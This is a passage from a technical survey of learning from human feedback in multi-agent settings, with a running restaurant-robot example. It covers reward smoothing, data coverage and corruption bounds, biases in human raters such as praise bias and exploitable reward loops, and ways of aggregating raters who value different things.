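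These results support collecting varied data, but they support the theory less strongly, because the agents in every task were cooperating and the charger problem depends on competition. A simpler explanation for the failure of expert-only data is that comparing two excellent episodes reveals little about what made either of them excellent. In Reference, the reward model trained only on expert play collapsed and gave no useful signal.

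The learning algorithm also mattered. In Overcooked, one alternative did about as well as the main method, but another scored 17 with the most varied dataset and 0 with the other three. In Spread, the main method did worse as the team grew. With seven agents, it scored -25.5 per agent, compared with -23.6 for agents acting at random.

### Smoothing rewards and penalising unfamiliar actions

Because a preference concerns whole episodes, the reward model can put almost all of an episode's reward on one step, and an agent has trouble learning from such a reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the squared difference between the predicted rewards of neighbouring steps. The penalty improved the score from -21.9 to -18.9 in Reference and from -22.2 to -20.8 in Spread. Of the other two tasks, Tag had slightly higher scores without the penalty (30.8 against 28.9), and Overcooked had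 scores of about 240 either way.

The researchers also penalised unfamiliar actions. They trained a separate model to estimate the probability that the teams in the dataset took each action in each situation, and added β × log(that probability) to the reward. With β at 1, an action that the teams took half the time lowers the reward by 0.7, and one that they took 1 percent of the time lowers it by 4.6.

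This penalty for behaviour missing from the data made a large difference. On the most varied Overcooked dataset, agents scored 0 without it, 150 with β at 1, and 239 with β at 10. In Tag, raising β from 0 to 10 raised the score from 4 to 29. The Overcooked agents also needed varied data, since those trained only on expert data scored 3 even with β at 10.

As in the comparison of feedback types by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, a more accurate reward model did not always produce a better agent. In Overcooked, the reward model trained only on expert data had a smaller average error than the one trained on all four kinds of data, but its agents scored almost nothing. The researchers point out that two reward models can give almost the same totals and still differ at nearly every important step, for example if one rewards each dish when it is cooked and the other when it is served.

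### What corrupted preferences add

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, presented in 2026, asks how much worse the outcome can get if some of the data are false. The analysis allows an attacker to inspect the whole dataset and change a share ε of it in any way, including the recorded behaviour. That covers dishonest raters as well as careless ones. Under uniform coverage, the paper's summary of its results puts the Nash gap at no more than roughly

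(1/ξ_R + 1/ξ_P) × H n ε^(1−o(1)) + H² n √poly(d) / (ξ_P √m)

Under unilateral coverage, the bound becomes

(1/√C_R + 1/√C_P + 1/√T₁) × (H^(5/2) n d^(3/4) √ε + H² n √poly(d) / √m)

Both leave out constants and logarithms.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of agents |
| H | Steps in an episode |
| d | Number of features describing a situation and everyone's actions |
| poly(d) | Some polynomial in d |
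| m | Number of comparisons |
| ε | Share of the data that is corrupt |
| ξ_R, ξ_P | How well the data cover rewards and changes of situation, under uniform coverage |
| C_R, C_P | The same, under unilateral coverage |
| T₁ | Steps the software spends searching for the reward estimates |

Under uniform coverage, the exponent 1−o(1) makes the corruption term almost proportional to ε when ε is small, whereas under unilateral coverage the term is proportional to √ε. Reducing the corrupt fraction of the data, ε, from 4 percent to 1 percent therefore cuts the term to about a quarter under uniform coverage, but only to half under unilateral coverage. Collecting more comparisons shrinks the terms containing m but not the corruption terms. Nobody has proved that √ε is unavoidable under unilateral coverage, so a better algorithm might narrow the difference.

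The formulas are more useful for comparing the two conditions than for predicting performance in a real kitchen. With 100 steps in an episode, or 50 seconds of kitchen time, H^(5/2) is 100,000, while the largest possible Nash gap grows only in proportion to H. Ignoring constants, ε would have to be below one in a million for the unilateral bound to be smaller than the largest possible gap. The bound for uniform coverage is enormous too, because the full theorem multiplies part of the corruption term by e^H, a factor missing from the paper's summary.

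Both algorithms have to examine every joint policy, which is impractical. The paper offers a faster algorithm that searches for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. In such an equilibrium, the agents can follow a shared random signal, and none of them would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The signal could be a light that is on when both robots should lift the pot and off when both should leave it. The faster algorithm's corruption term is still proportional to √ε.

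### Covering departures during live training

In live training, the supervisor can judge only what the current team does, though random variation in the robots' actions produces some departures from the team's routine. If each of the two robots independently makes an unusual choice one time in ten, then at a given step exactly one of them does so 18 percent of the time and both do so 1 percent of the time. But a different route to the tables might take ten unusual choices in a row, which the runner would make by chance once in ten billion attempts.

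A designer can instead have one robot follow an alternative policy for a few minutes while the other keeps to its routine, and then switch their roles. The idealised version of MAGPIE compares the current team with teams in which one agent has changed in this way, but it needs a great many comparisons. A robot that faces ten situations with two actions in each has 1,024 possible policies. Mu and colleagues' procedure would need about 2,000 comparisons to confirm that neither of two such robots has a better policy. At two seconds each, these would take more than an hour, not counting the time to watch the clips.

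Software can reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing the most informative ones. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied this for language models in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They treat training as a game in which two models answer the same prompt and a judge prefers one answer. Learning the equilibrium from a fixed dataset requires data that cover the best model's answers against those of every possible rival, which is much like unilateral coverage. They argue that this is unrealistic for long answers. When they compared two models from the same family, a typical answer from one was about e⁴⁵⁶ times as likely under that model as under the other.

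Their remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. The main model gives its best guess, while a second model looks for answers that the preference model is most uncertain about. In practice, they replaced this search with the simpler method of sampling four answers from the main model and keeping the best. After three rounds, the judge preferred the resulting model's answers 78 percent of the time over those of a model trained on a fixed dataset. On a separate test with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model's win rate was 17.7 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for the fixed-data model.

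In the study, a preference model supplied the training judgements in large batches, and only one language model was learning. The new method also needed at least three comparisons per prompt to pick the best of four answers, while the fixed-data method used one. So the study supports collecting feedback as behaviour changes, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better coverage.

### When the cook speeds up

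Even a judgement that was right at the time can become misleading. Suppose the cook plates a dish every 60 seconds. After each delivery, the runner can clear tables for 40 seconds or go back and stand at the counter. Clearing tables fits into the wait, so the supervisor rates it +0.6 and standing at the counter -0.2.

The cook then learns to plate a dish every 20 seconds. Food now goes cold while the runner clears tables, so the supervisor rates clearing -0.4. The same behaviour now has worse consequences, even though the supervisor's standards haven't changed (drift in raters' standards is a separate problem). From one agent's point of view, the world keeps changing because its teammates are learning, which researchers call non-stationarity.

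Suppose a TAMER runner predicts +0.6 for clearing and -0.2 for going back. With a step size of 0.1, its prediction for clearing after k new judgements of -0.4 is -0.4 + 0.9ᵏ, which first drops below -0.2 at the sixteenth judgement. If the supervisor judges one such choice in eight, the runner will let about 128 dishes cool before it switches to going back.

A reward model that gives equal weight to all its past data can be much slower to respond to new ratings. If it has 100 old ratings of +0.6 for clearing, the average falls below -0.2 only after more than 400 new ratings of -0.4.

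The software could give old judgements less weight, as M3HF does with its older rewards. The runner would adapt sooner but lose what it had learned about working with a slow cook, which it would need again if the cook slowed down.

Where possible, it is better to include the cook's speed in the reward model's input. The old ratings then stay correct, because clearing tables is still a good idea when the cook is slow. MAGPIE's theory also takes the other agents into account. It assumes that a teacher's preference between two stretches of behaviour never changes, and each stretch includes what all the agents did. But the reward model still has no ratings of a runner working with a fast cook, so the designer has to collect some.

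### Pairing agents with unfamiliar partners

Giving robots new partners is one way to test whether they have learned more than each other's habits. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination, because the partners have never practised together. They train several teams separately, then pair agents from different teams. An agent's score with its original partner is the self-play score, and its score with a new partner is the cross-play score.

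Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (*OvercookedV2*, 2025) trained ten such teams of two for each kitchen layout, using the game's reward and no human feedback. In a small open kitchen, agents scored 259 with their training partners and 257 with unfamiliar ones. In a larger kitchen built around a long counter, the score fell from 163 with training partners to 59 with unfamiliar ones, and some pairs failed completely.

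To find the cause, they recorded situations that arose when agents that had not trained together were paired, and started further training from those situations. Each agent still trained only with its usual partner, so the newly paired agents could not develop shared conventions. In the larger kitchen, the score with unfamiliar partners (cross-play) rose from 59 to 140, and the score with usual partners (self-play) rose to 184. Much of the original problem therefore came from unfamiliar situations, such as a partner standing in an unexpected place.

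Wider coverage helped much less when teamwork depended on a private code. In one of the new kitchens, only one agent could see which recipe to make. Teams invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and scored 154 with their usual partners. With strangers they scored -55, because they kept delivering the wrong dish. Training from the strangers' situations raised this only to -17. A button would have displayed the recipe, but the agents had learned to avoid it because pressing it reduced their score.

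The kitchen supervisor might give such a team excellent ratings without noticing the code, and the problem would appear only when a new runner arrived. The designer could test for it by training a second pair of robots separately, swapping the runners, and counting how many correct dishes reach the tables. This takes twice as much of the supervisor's time. Pairing the cook with a copy of the runner saved early in training would take less, but the old copy may already share some of the team's habits.

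### A stable team can still be a bad one

An obvious objection is that people want hot food, not an equilibrium. A team at an equilibrium may still leave the stock pot on the stove when lifting it together would be better.

Data with unilateral coverage can even leave out the better option. Suppose the data cover the equilibrium in which neither robot lifts the pot. They then also include the cook lifting alone and the runner lifting alone, both of which go badly. They may not include the robots lifting together, because that requires both robots to depart from the equilibrium at once. An algorithm could then find an equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees, in which the robots never lift the pot.

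Whether a joint behaviour is an equilibrium also depends on the rewards used in training. If both robots earn high ratings by hurrying past the supervisor with empty covered dishes, and either would be rated lower if it slowed down, then hurrying is an equilibrium. The game that Ye and colleagues study ties its equilibrium more closely to people's judgements. If the method puts little weight on staying close to the original model, the equilibrium is a model whose answers the judge prefers to any rival's at least half the time. Whether those answers are good still depends on the judge being right.

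Equilibrium still has some use as a goal despite this objection. When agents share one reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on the highest possible total. A large Nash gap is therefore a sign that the team can do better, though a small gap is weak evidence that it is doing well.

In the kitchen example, the designer should record some evenings when both robots change their routine together and some when only one does. This is practical with two robots, but nobody could try every combination with eight, so someone who knows the work would have to suggest promising ones, such as lifting the pot together.

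## Errors, drift and bias in the people who rate

A supervisor who sees every relevant behaviour can still give misleading ratings. Some of these errors are regular enough to measure, but the experiments that did so used either a single learner or a scripted animal that only seemed to learn. The effect of these errors on a team of robots is therefore partly guesswork.

### More praise than blame

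Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, measured the praise bias in the cake-baking experiment. On average, 69.8 percent of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of their session, which counts against the researchers' initial explanation that the agent was earning more praise as it improved.

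They suggest two explanations for why people gave more praise than criticism. People may have been encouraging the agent as they would a person, and several said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on criticism because the agent didn't visibly react to it. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 paper by Thomaz and Breazeal, describes follow-up experiments that fit both. Praise and blame evened out when participants could aim a reward at the robot itself. When the robot could undo a bad action, participants felt less ignored and the robot learned faster.

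The bias toward positive ratings doesn't appear in every experiment. In one with virtual dogs (described below), 39 people rated every possible move on a scale from -1 to +1, and their average rating was -0.03. Each dog made only one move, so people had little reason to encourage it.

Generosity matters most for a learner that needs criticism to try something new. Suppose waiting at the counter deserves -0.1, but a generous supervisor gives it +0.1. A TAMER runner that predicts 0 for an untried action will keep waiting. A designer can look for generous ratings in the early data. If the slider is above zero 70 percent of the time in an hour when half the dishes go to the wrong table, the supervisor is probably too generous.

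### Praise for what comes next

In the cake-baking experiment, 8 of the 18 participants attached fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the last object the agent had used. Many had tried to point the agent to the next object, and many stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed that doing so had no effect.

The usual correction for reaction time is harmful when the supervisor gives feedback in anticipation of an action. Suppose the runner hesitates at the counter, and at five seconds the supervisor pushes the slider to +0.8 to urge it on. The runner lifts the plate at six seconds. Software that shifts feedback back by one second credits the runner with +0.8 for standing still at four seconds.

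A designer can detect this fault by aligning the slider readings with a recording. If the slider tends to rise before the runner picks up a plate, the supervisor is giving hints. Adding a separate control for hints fixes this better than changing the time shift. MacQuarrie reports that the agent needed 39 percent fewer actions to learn the cake task when people had such a control. A companion paper by Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) also found significant improvements on several measures.

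### Judging against the agent's current skill

COACH assumes that people judge an action against what the agent usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether ratings depend on the agent's current policy. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares.

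Each participant read in the instructions that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long way round them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared how participants rated the first step of that round on a scale from -50 to +50.

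| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

People who had watched a bad dog praised the same step that the others criticized. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations between 20 and 25, and the paper doesn't state how many people took part. Still, the difference between the bad-dog group and each other group was statistically significant.

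The ratings only partly fit COACH's assumption. The alright dog always took the long way round, so doing so again had an advantage of 0, yet people gave it -18.3. They were no harsher on the good dog, even though its behaviour had got worse. Perhaps they were annoyed that the alright dog had ignored two rounds of feedback. The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on the current policy, but weaker evidence that they equal the advantage.

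Such ratings can be useful for teaching in stages. Suppose the runner has three routes to a table, worth 1, 3 and 5. The middle route has an advantage of +2 when the runner always takes the worst route, and -2 once it always takes the best. A supervisor who praises the middle route in the first week and criticises it in the third is consistent, but a reward model trained on the pooled ratings from both weeks, with only the route as input, will score the middle route near 0.

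MacGlashan and colleagues also showed the damage on a real robot, with one of the paper's authors as the trainer. Using TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it moved forward, because that reward was weaker than the earlier bursts and so lowered the reward the robot predicted for staying still.

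When a supervisor rates two robots, the standard for one may depend on how well the other performs. If the cook becomes very good, a runner that hasn't changed may start to look slow, and its ratings may fall even where its work is as useful as before.

### Rewards meant as messages

A learner can treat a reward as something to collect or as a message that it did the right thing. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), designed a task in which these two interpretations lead to different behaviour. A dog on a grid of nine squares has to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. If a teacher praises each correct step, a dog that treats praise as a message learns the route, but a dog that tries to collect praise can walk most of the way to the house, cut back through the garden, be scolded twice, and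 start again to get more praise.

In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single moves, each by a different dog, using a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Their ratings for the six-step loop added up to +1.20 on average. When asked about two scoldings followed by four praises, 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer that to nothing, so most of them did not think the scoldings would outweigh the praise. Judging by their own answers about what dogs like, 36 of them had created at least one loop that a dog would find worth repeating.

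Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by pacing up and down. Eight fitted neither group. The labels on the slider made little difference. In a repeat with 80 people, 36 of the 40 given physical labels (a shock, a tap, a rub, a biscuit) created reward loops like this, as did 35 of the 40 given verbal ones.

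To test whether teachers correct the problem as the learner improves, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog that followed a script and got better over several days. On the last day, the dog walked the loop and still earned +0.67 on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), a shorter first report of the work, reports that the total was positive for 24 participants. When another 41 people saw seven days of perfect behaviour first, the average fell to +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Rewards for the steps along the path shrank but didn't disappear. The participants knew that the dog had improved, since their estimates of its ability had an average correlation above 0.9 with its true ability.

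In the last experiments, people gave live feedback to a dog controlled by a real learning algorithm. Each of the two versions had 180 participants, about 30 for each of six algorithms. Two of the algorithms treated feedback as evidence about the correct action, and four were designed to maximise it as reward. People taught the first two the whole task. They taught the other four to stay on the path, but usually not to enter the house, because those dogs kept circling to get more praise. There was no evidence that people reduced the rewards their dogs were exploiting.

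All six algorithms learned the task from simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival at the house, so the reward-maximisers could have learned it from different feedback. This is strong evidence against treating untrained people's ratings as ordinary rewards, at least when the task has no other reward to offset them. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people who are punished also interpret the punishment as a message.

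A designer can test for exploitable praise before training on it. They can find recorded stretches in which a robot returned to where it started without achieving anything, then add up the ratings. If walking to a table with a plate is rated +0.5 and walking back with it is rated -0.2, each pointless round trip gives the robot a total of +0.3.

### Fatigue and lapses

Several earlier studies found that people give less feedback as a session goes on. Fatigue could explain this, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a habit of praising only improvements could too. But in the cake-baking experiment, where participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues attribute the rise to people realising that their feedback was working.

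A designer can tell whether a supervisor is tired or has only stopped praising routine work by checking how they react when a skilled robot makes a new mistake. A tired supervisor is likely to react late or not at all, whereas one who isn't tired should still react quickly.

With a slider, a short lapse in attention can produce many errors. If the supervisor looks away for ten seconds with the slider at +0.6, the software records 20 approving readings of behaviour that nobody watched, and these errors don't cancel out. A long run of identical readings while the robots' behaviour changes is a warning sign of inattention, although the supervisor may just be content.

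### How Pref-GUIDE handles inconsistent ratings

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen try to train a better reward model from slider readings that have some of these faults. They reused the *GUIDE* recordings, which have five minutes of ratings per person for bowling and ten for each maze game, and continued training the agents after the people had stopped rating.

The researchers argue that raters' standards drift, and support this mainly with plots. An image-recognition network converted each short clip into a list of numbers, and a second program plotted the clips so that similar ones were close together. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, though this was less clear in bowling. For one rater, the researchers also picked out pairs of nearly identical clips at least 100 steps apart and showed that the rater had rated them differently.

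This is good evidence of inconsistency, but it doesn't establish drift. Random errors or a misjudged reaction delay would also scatter the colours. Each clip shows only three frames, while the rater remembers what came before. A clip of an agent exploring a corner of the maze for the first time could look identical to one of it returning, lost, for the fourth time, yet deserve a different rating. Demonstrating drift would require showing that ratings of the same behaviour moved in a consistent direction over time.

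The first version of the method, Pref-GUIDE Individual, trains a separate reward model for each rater. The method compares every pair of clips in a five-second window (ten readings, so 45 pairs) and marks the clip with the higher rating as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the slider's range (0.1 on a scale from -1 to +1), it records a tie. The window then moves forward by one reading. The reward model learns from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula.

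Short windows remove most of the effect of slow drift. Suppose a supervisor becomes steadily stricter, so that a delivery rated +0.6 at the start gets +0.3 ten minutes later. The same delivery is rated 0.24 lower in the ninth minute than in the first. Within five seconds, its rating falls by only about 0.0025, far less than the margin for a tie.

The windows may also help because clips five seconds apart usually come from the same stage of a task. *STAIR* (2025), a study of multi-stage tasks, found that comparing clips from different stages, such as walking to an object and handling it, gives uninformative feedback.

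Windows turn ten minutes of readings into 10,755 different pairs, but these rest on only about 300 considered judgements. The method also doesn't remove errors that change within a window. If the software's estimate of the supervisor's reaction time is off by a second, every rating is two readings out of place, and the wrong clip can rank higher.

The second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the raters' 50 individual models. Each model scores both clips in a pair and contributes 1 if it prefers clip A, 0 if it prefers clip B and 0.5 for a tie. The average becomes the label. If 35 models prefer A, 5 are tied and 10 prefer B, the label is 37.5/50, or 0.75. The software then trains a final reward model on these labels. Each vote is an estimate of how a rater would have judged behaviour that the rater mostly never saw.

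The agents trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. Ji and Chen report results for the 15 raters with the best cognitive test scores and for all 50. With the top 15, the individual version clearly beat GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure, which they attribute to noise and bias in the weaker raters' feedback. Voting did best with both groups, and in the two maze games it even beat the reward written by experts. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it is hard to say how large the differences were.

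The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Among the top 15 raters, the individual version did worse without either the short windows or the margin for ties. In the voting version, replacing the averaged label with a simple majority decision lowered performance. Training one reward model on everyone's data together worked better than voting in bowling but worse in the maze games.

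Like *GUIDE*, the study did not include a comparison in which training continued on the task's reward alone. It therefore shows that the new reward models worked better than GUIDE's, but not how much any reward model added at this stage.

The 15 raters with the lowest test scores made up 30 percent of the raters and supplied between 29.0 and 30.0 percent of the winning votes, depending on the task. The top 15 supplied between 29.9 and 31.0 percent. If the low scorers' models were much noisier, they should have been on the losing side more often. Ji and Chen think that voting dilutes the noise while keeping what raters have in common. Test scores may also be a poor guide to how well someone's ratings match the majority's. In either case, the majority can be wrong, so a rater's share of winning votes doesn't measure accuracy.

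### What voting can and cannot repair

Suppose five people judge which of two deliveries was better, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

or about 84 percent. The terms cover exactly three, four and five correct answers. With 51 such raters, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

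Now suppose one robot carries a covered dish briskly and the other carries an uncovered dish with care. The covered dish is empty. The brisk delivery looks better, so each rater is right only 30 percent of the time. The same calculation gives

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 = 0.163

The majority is right about 16 percent of the time, which is worse than asking one person. With 51 raters, it would be right less than 1 percent of the time.

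Real data are likely to mix the two cases. If raters are right 80 percent of the time on four-fifths of the clips and 30 percent of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is still 70 percent. But a majority vote of five raters is right only 79 percent of the time, and adding more raters never raises that above 81 percent. A designer who knows only the overall accuracy would expect voting to work much better.

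Voting also can't remove drift that all the raters share, for example if everyone becomes stricter as the robots improve. Short windows are the better tool for that. (If raters disagree because they want different things, there may be no error for a vote to repair.)

### Checks on raters

Researchers can measure both noise and drift by showing raters the same clip more than once. Suppose a supervisor rates 20 clips at the start of an evening and again at the end. If the changes in rating have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their average is about 0.4/√20, or 0.09. An average fall of 0.2 is therefore probably a real change in standards, while large changes in both directions that average to zero suggest noise.

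The designer can't tell from the repeated clips why the raters' standard moved. Following the dog experiment, the designer could show some raters a clip after footage of a clumsy team and others the same clip after footage of a skilled one. If the groups' ratings differed, that would suggest raters judge behaviour relative to the skill they have just seen. People may rate recordings differently from live behaviour, so the robots could also perform a short scripted routine occasionally during live training.

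Clips with known answers measure a rater's accuracy, which can serve as the reliability figure C in the policy-shaping formula. The clips have to include hard cases, because if every one shows a dropped tray or a perfect delivery, the test measures only whether the rater is paying attention. Some should look misleading, such as the empty covered dish. Others should show one robot doing its job while the other fails, to test whether raters blame the right one.

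A short test is easier to pass by luck than a long one. A rater who guesses between two clips has about a 6 percent chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 right, but only about a 0.3 percent chance of getting at least 35 out of 50, the same proportion.

Agreement between raters is easier to measure than accuracy because nobody needs to know the correct answer, but it is also easier to misinterpret. Two independent raters who are each right 70 percent of the time agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, of two-way choices, and so do two who are each right 30 percent of the time. Low agreement is a reason to look at the clips again, but raters can also agree because the same misleading appearance fooled them all.

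An outcome measure can catch a mistake that raters share and that nobody thought to put in the test clips. In the kitchen, someone who hasn't seen the supervisor's ratings could check a random sample of deliveries each evening to see whether the dishes are full and match the orders. The designer could then compare the results with the ratings. If the average rating rises from 0.3 to 0.6 over a month while the share of correct, full dishes stays at 80 percent, the ratings are no longer tracking delivery quality, and the designer should pause training on them until the cause is clear.

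## Combining raters who value different things

Two raters can watch the same runner bring a dish to the table, notice everything that matters, and still rate the delivery differently, because one cares more about hot food and the other about clean tablecloths. Lifting the lid at the table shows whether the dish is full, but not whether the runner should have arrived a minute sooner or spilled less on the way.

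### Mistakes and disagreements

Averaging cancels rater noise, so if a delivery deserves +0.4 and twenty raters each miss by a little, their average will be close to +0.4. But suppose ten raters want the runner to hurry and give it +0.8, while the other ten want it to slow down and give it 0. The average is again +0.4, a score none of them gave. A reward model that predicts one number for each delivery learns +0.4 in both cases and treats the spread around it as noise. Majority voting, as in Pref-GUIDE, treats the smaller group's answers as errors.

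The repeated clips used to detect noise also help to separate mistakes from different priorities, because a rater with different priorities gives the same answers again. Biased raters are also consistent, so the designer should then give everyone the facts, such as the delivery time, the number of spills and what was under the lid. If the raters then agree, somebody had made a mistake. If they still disagree, they probably want different things, and collecting more ratings won't resolve the disagreement.

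### Ten raters and one choice

Suppose ten raters use the slider to compare fast service with careful handling, where +1 means strongly preferring speed and -1 means strongly preferring care. Six slightly prefer speed, at +0.2, and four strongly prefer care, at -0.9.

| | The six | The four | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | +0.2 | -0.9 | -0.24 (care) | +0.2 (speed) |
| The six exaggerate | +1 | -0.9 | +0.24 (speed) | +1 (speed) |
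| Everyone exaggerates | +1 | -1 | +0.2 (speed) | +1 (speed) |

A majority vote selects speed. The mean selects care because the four raters who prefer it feel more strongly, but averaging also rewards exaggeration. Each of the other six who changes their rating from +0.2 to +1 raises the mean by 0.08, so four of them are enough to switch the result to speed. If everyone moves to the end of the scale, the mean gives the same result as a majority vote and no longer reflects how strongly people feel. Even honest ratings are hard to average if people use the scale differently, so that one person's -0.9 means the same as another's -0.4.

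The median is the middle rating when the ratings are in order (with ten raters, halfway between the fifth and sixth). It favours speed in all three rows. The six can raise it, but it was already positive, and the four can't change it by going from -0.9 to -1. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly the four feel, so it would be the same whether they found spills mildly annoying or had all been scalded.

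The choice between the mean and the median therefore depends on whether strong feelings should count for more, and whether raters will report them honestly. The restaurant's owner has to judge both, since neither can be determined from the ratings.

### What a reward model does with hidden disagreement

Fitting a reward model to everyone's pooled preference comparisons combines their conflicting preferences by a particular rule, though the designer may not realise it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that rule is. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, their mood or the instruction they were following.

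The standard method, which fits scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, provably ranks options by their Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the options, and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. The option with the most points wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

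When raters compare only fast service and careful handling, the Borda count agrees with the majority and picks speed. Suppose the clips also show the runner carrying dishes carefully but taking a long detour. The six raters rank the options fast, careful, detour, and the other four rank them careful, detour, fast.

| Option | Points from the six | Points from the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 × 2 = 12 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 12 |
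| Careful | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 14 |
| Detour | 6 × 0 = 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 |

Careful handling now wins, although nobody has changed their mind and all ten raters prefer careful handling to the detour. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these rankings predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer careful to fast, when only 40 percent do. So whoever chooses the clips can affect the winner without changing any ratings. Comparing the model's predictions with the raw answers for each pair would reveal the problem.

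Here the rule happened to favour the people with strong feelings, but it can just as easily work against them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, and the students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. To use invented numbers, suppose that each of eight students loses 1 point in wasted time by reading the information, and each of two others gains 20 points. Including it adds 3.2 points per student on average, but 80 percent of the students would vote against it.

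This happens because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much. If the four had preferred care by 0.1 instead of 0.9, their comparisons would have been the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the mean ratings from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Fitting a model directly to numerical ratings recovers the mean, which gives the slider an advantage here, but raters can shift the mean by exaggerating.

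Another of their theorems shows that the standard method is safe if raters' departures from the average are random, independent, and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. The reward model then puts the options in the same order as the mean. Careless mistakes fit these conditions fairly well, but the departures of the six and the four don't, because they depend on the option.

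### Learning the spread as well as the score

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each option. In one version, the model gives each option a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92 percent of raters prefer A. If A's spread is 2, the figure falls to 69 percent. A large spread marks an option that people disagree about, and it doesn't shrink as more data arrive.

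They tested this on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. In half the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers mixed the halves without labeling them for the model. The share of variation in scores that the model could explain from the text fell to 53 percent, from 89 percent for the helpfulness half alone and 77 percent for the harmlessness half alone. From a drop like that, a designer can infer that something hidden from the model is affecting people's choices.

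The researchers also checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one when a user had tried to trick the chatbot. A standard model trained on the mixed data did so 25 percent of the time. A model that learned a range of possible scores did so 32 percent of the time when the researchers ranked answers by average score, but 13 percent when they ranked them by the bottom 1 percent of the range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68 to 66 percent. They tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

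In the kitchen, ranking by the bottom of the range would steer the runner away from anything that some raters hate. This helps the four, but it also gives more power to a rater who pretends to hate something.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A more direct way to help the four is to choose the policy with the highest rating from its least satisfied group. Suppose the six rate fast service +0.6 and careful handling +0.4, while the four rate them -0.5 and +0.4. The gaps are the same as before. The least satisfied group's rating is -0.5 under fast service, while both groups rate careful handling +0.4, so this rule selects careful handling.

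MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, applies the idea to human feedback. It groups people by their preferences and then learns one policy for all the groups, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026).

The rule ignores how many people hold each view. If 99 people held the majority view and one person held the other, it would still pick care. It also depends on how the designer draws the groups and on ratings being comparable between them. Finally, it rewards raters for exaggerating their complaints. If the six claimed that careful handling was a -0.6 experience, that would become the worse-off group's rating under careful handling, and the rule would switch to speed.

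### Separate value systems for clusters of people

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people largely agree on what values such as speed and care mean but weight them differently. They call a person's set of weights a value system, and they avoid choosing a single compromise between people.

Suppose delivery A scores 5 for speed and 2 for care, and delivery B scores 3 and 5. A rater who weights speed at 0.8 and care at 0.2 values A at 4.4 and B at 3.4. A rater who weights speed at 0.4 and care at 0.6 values A at 3.2 and B at 4.2. The two raters agree about what happened in both deliveries, but the first prefers A and the second prefers B.

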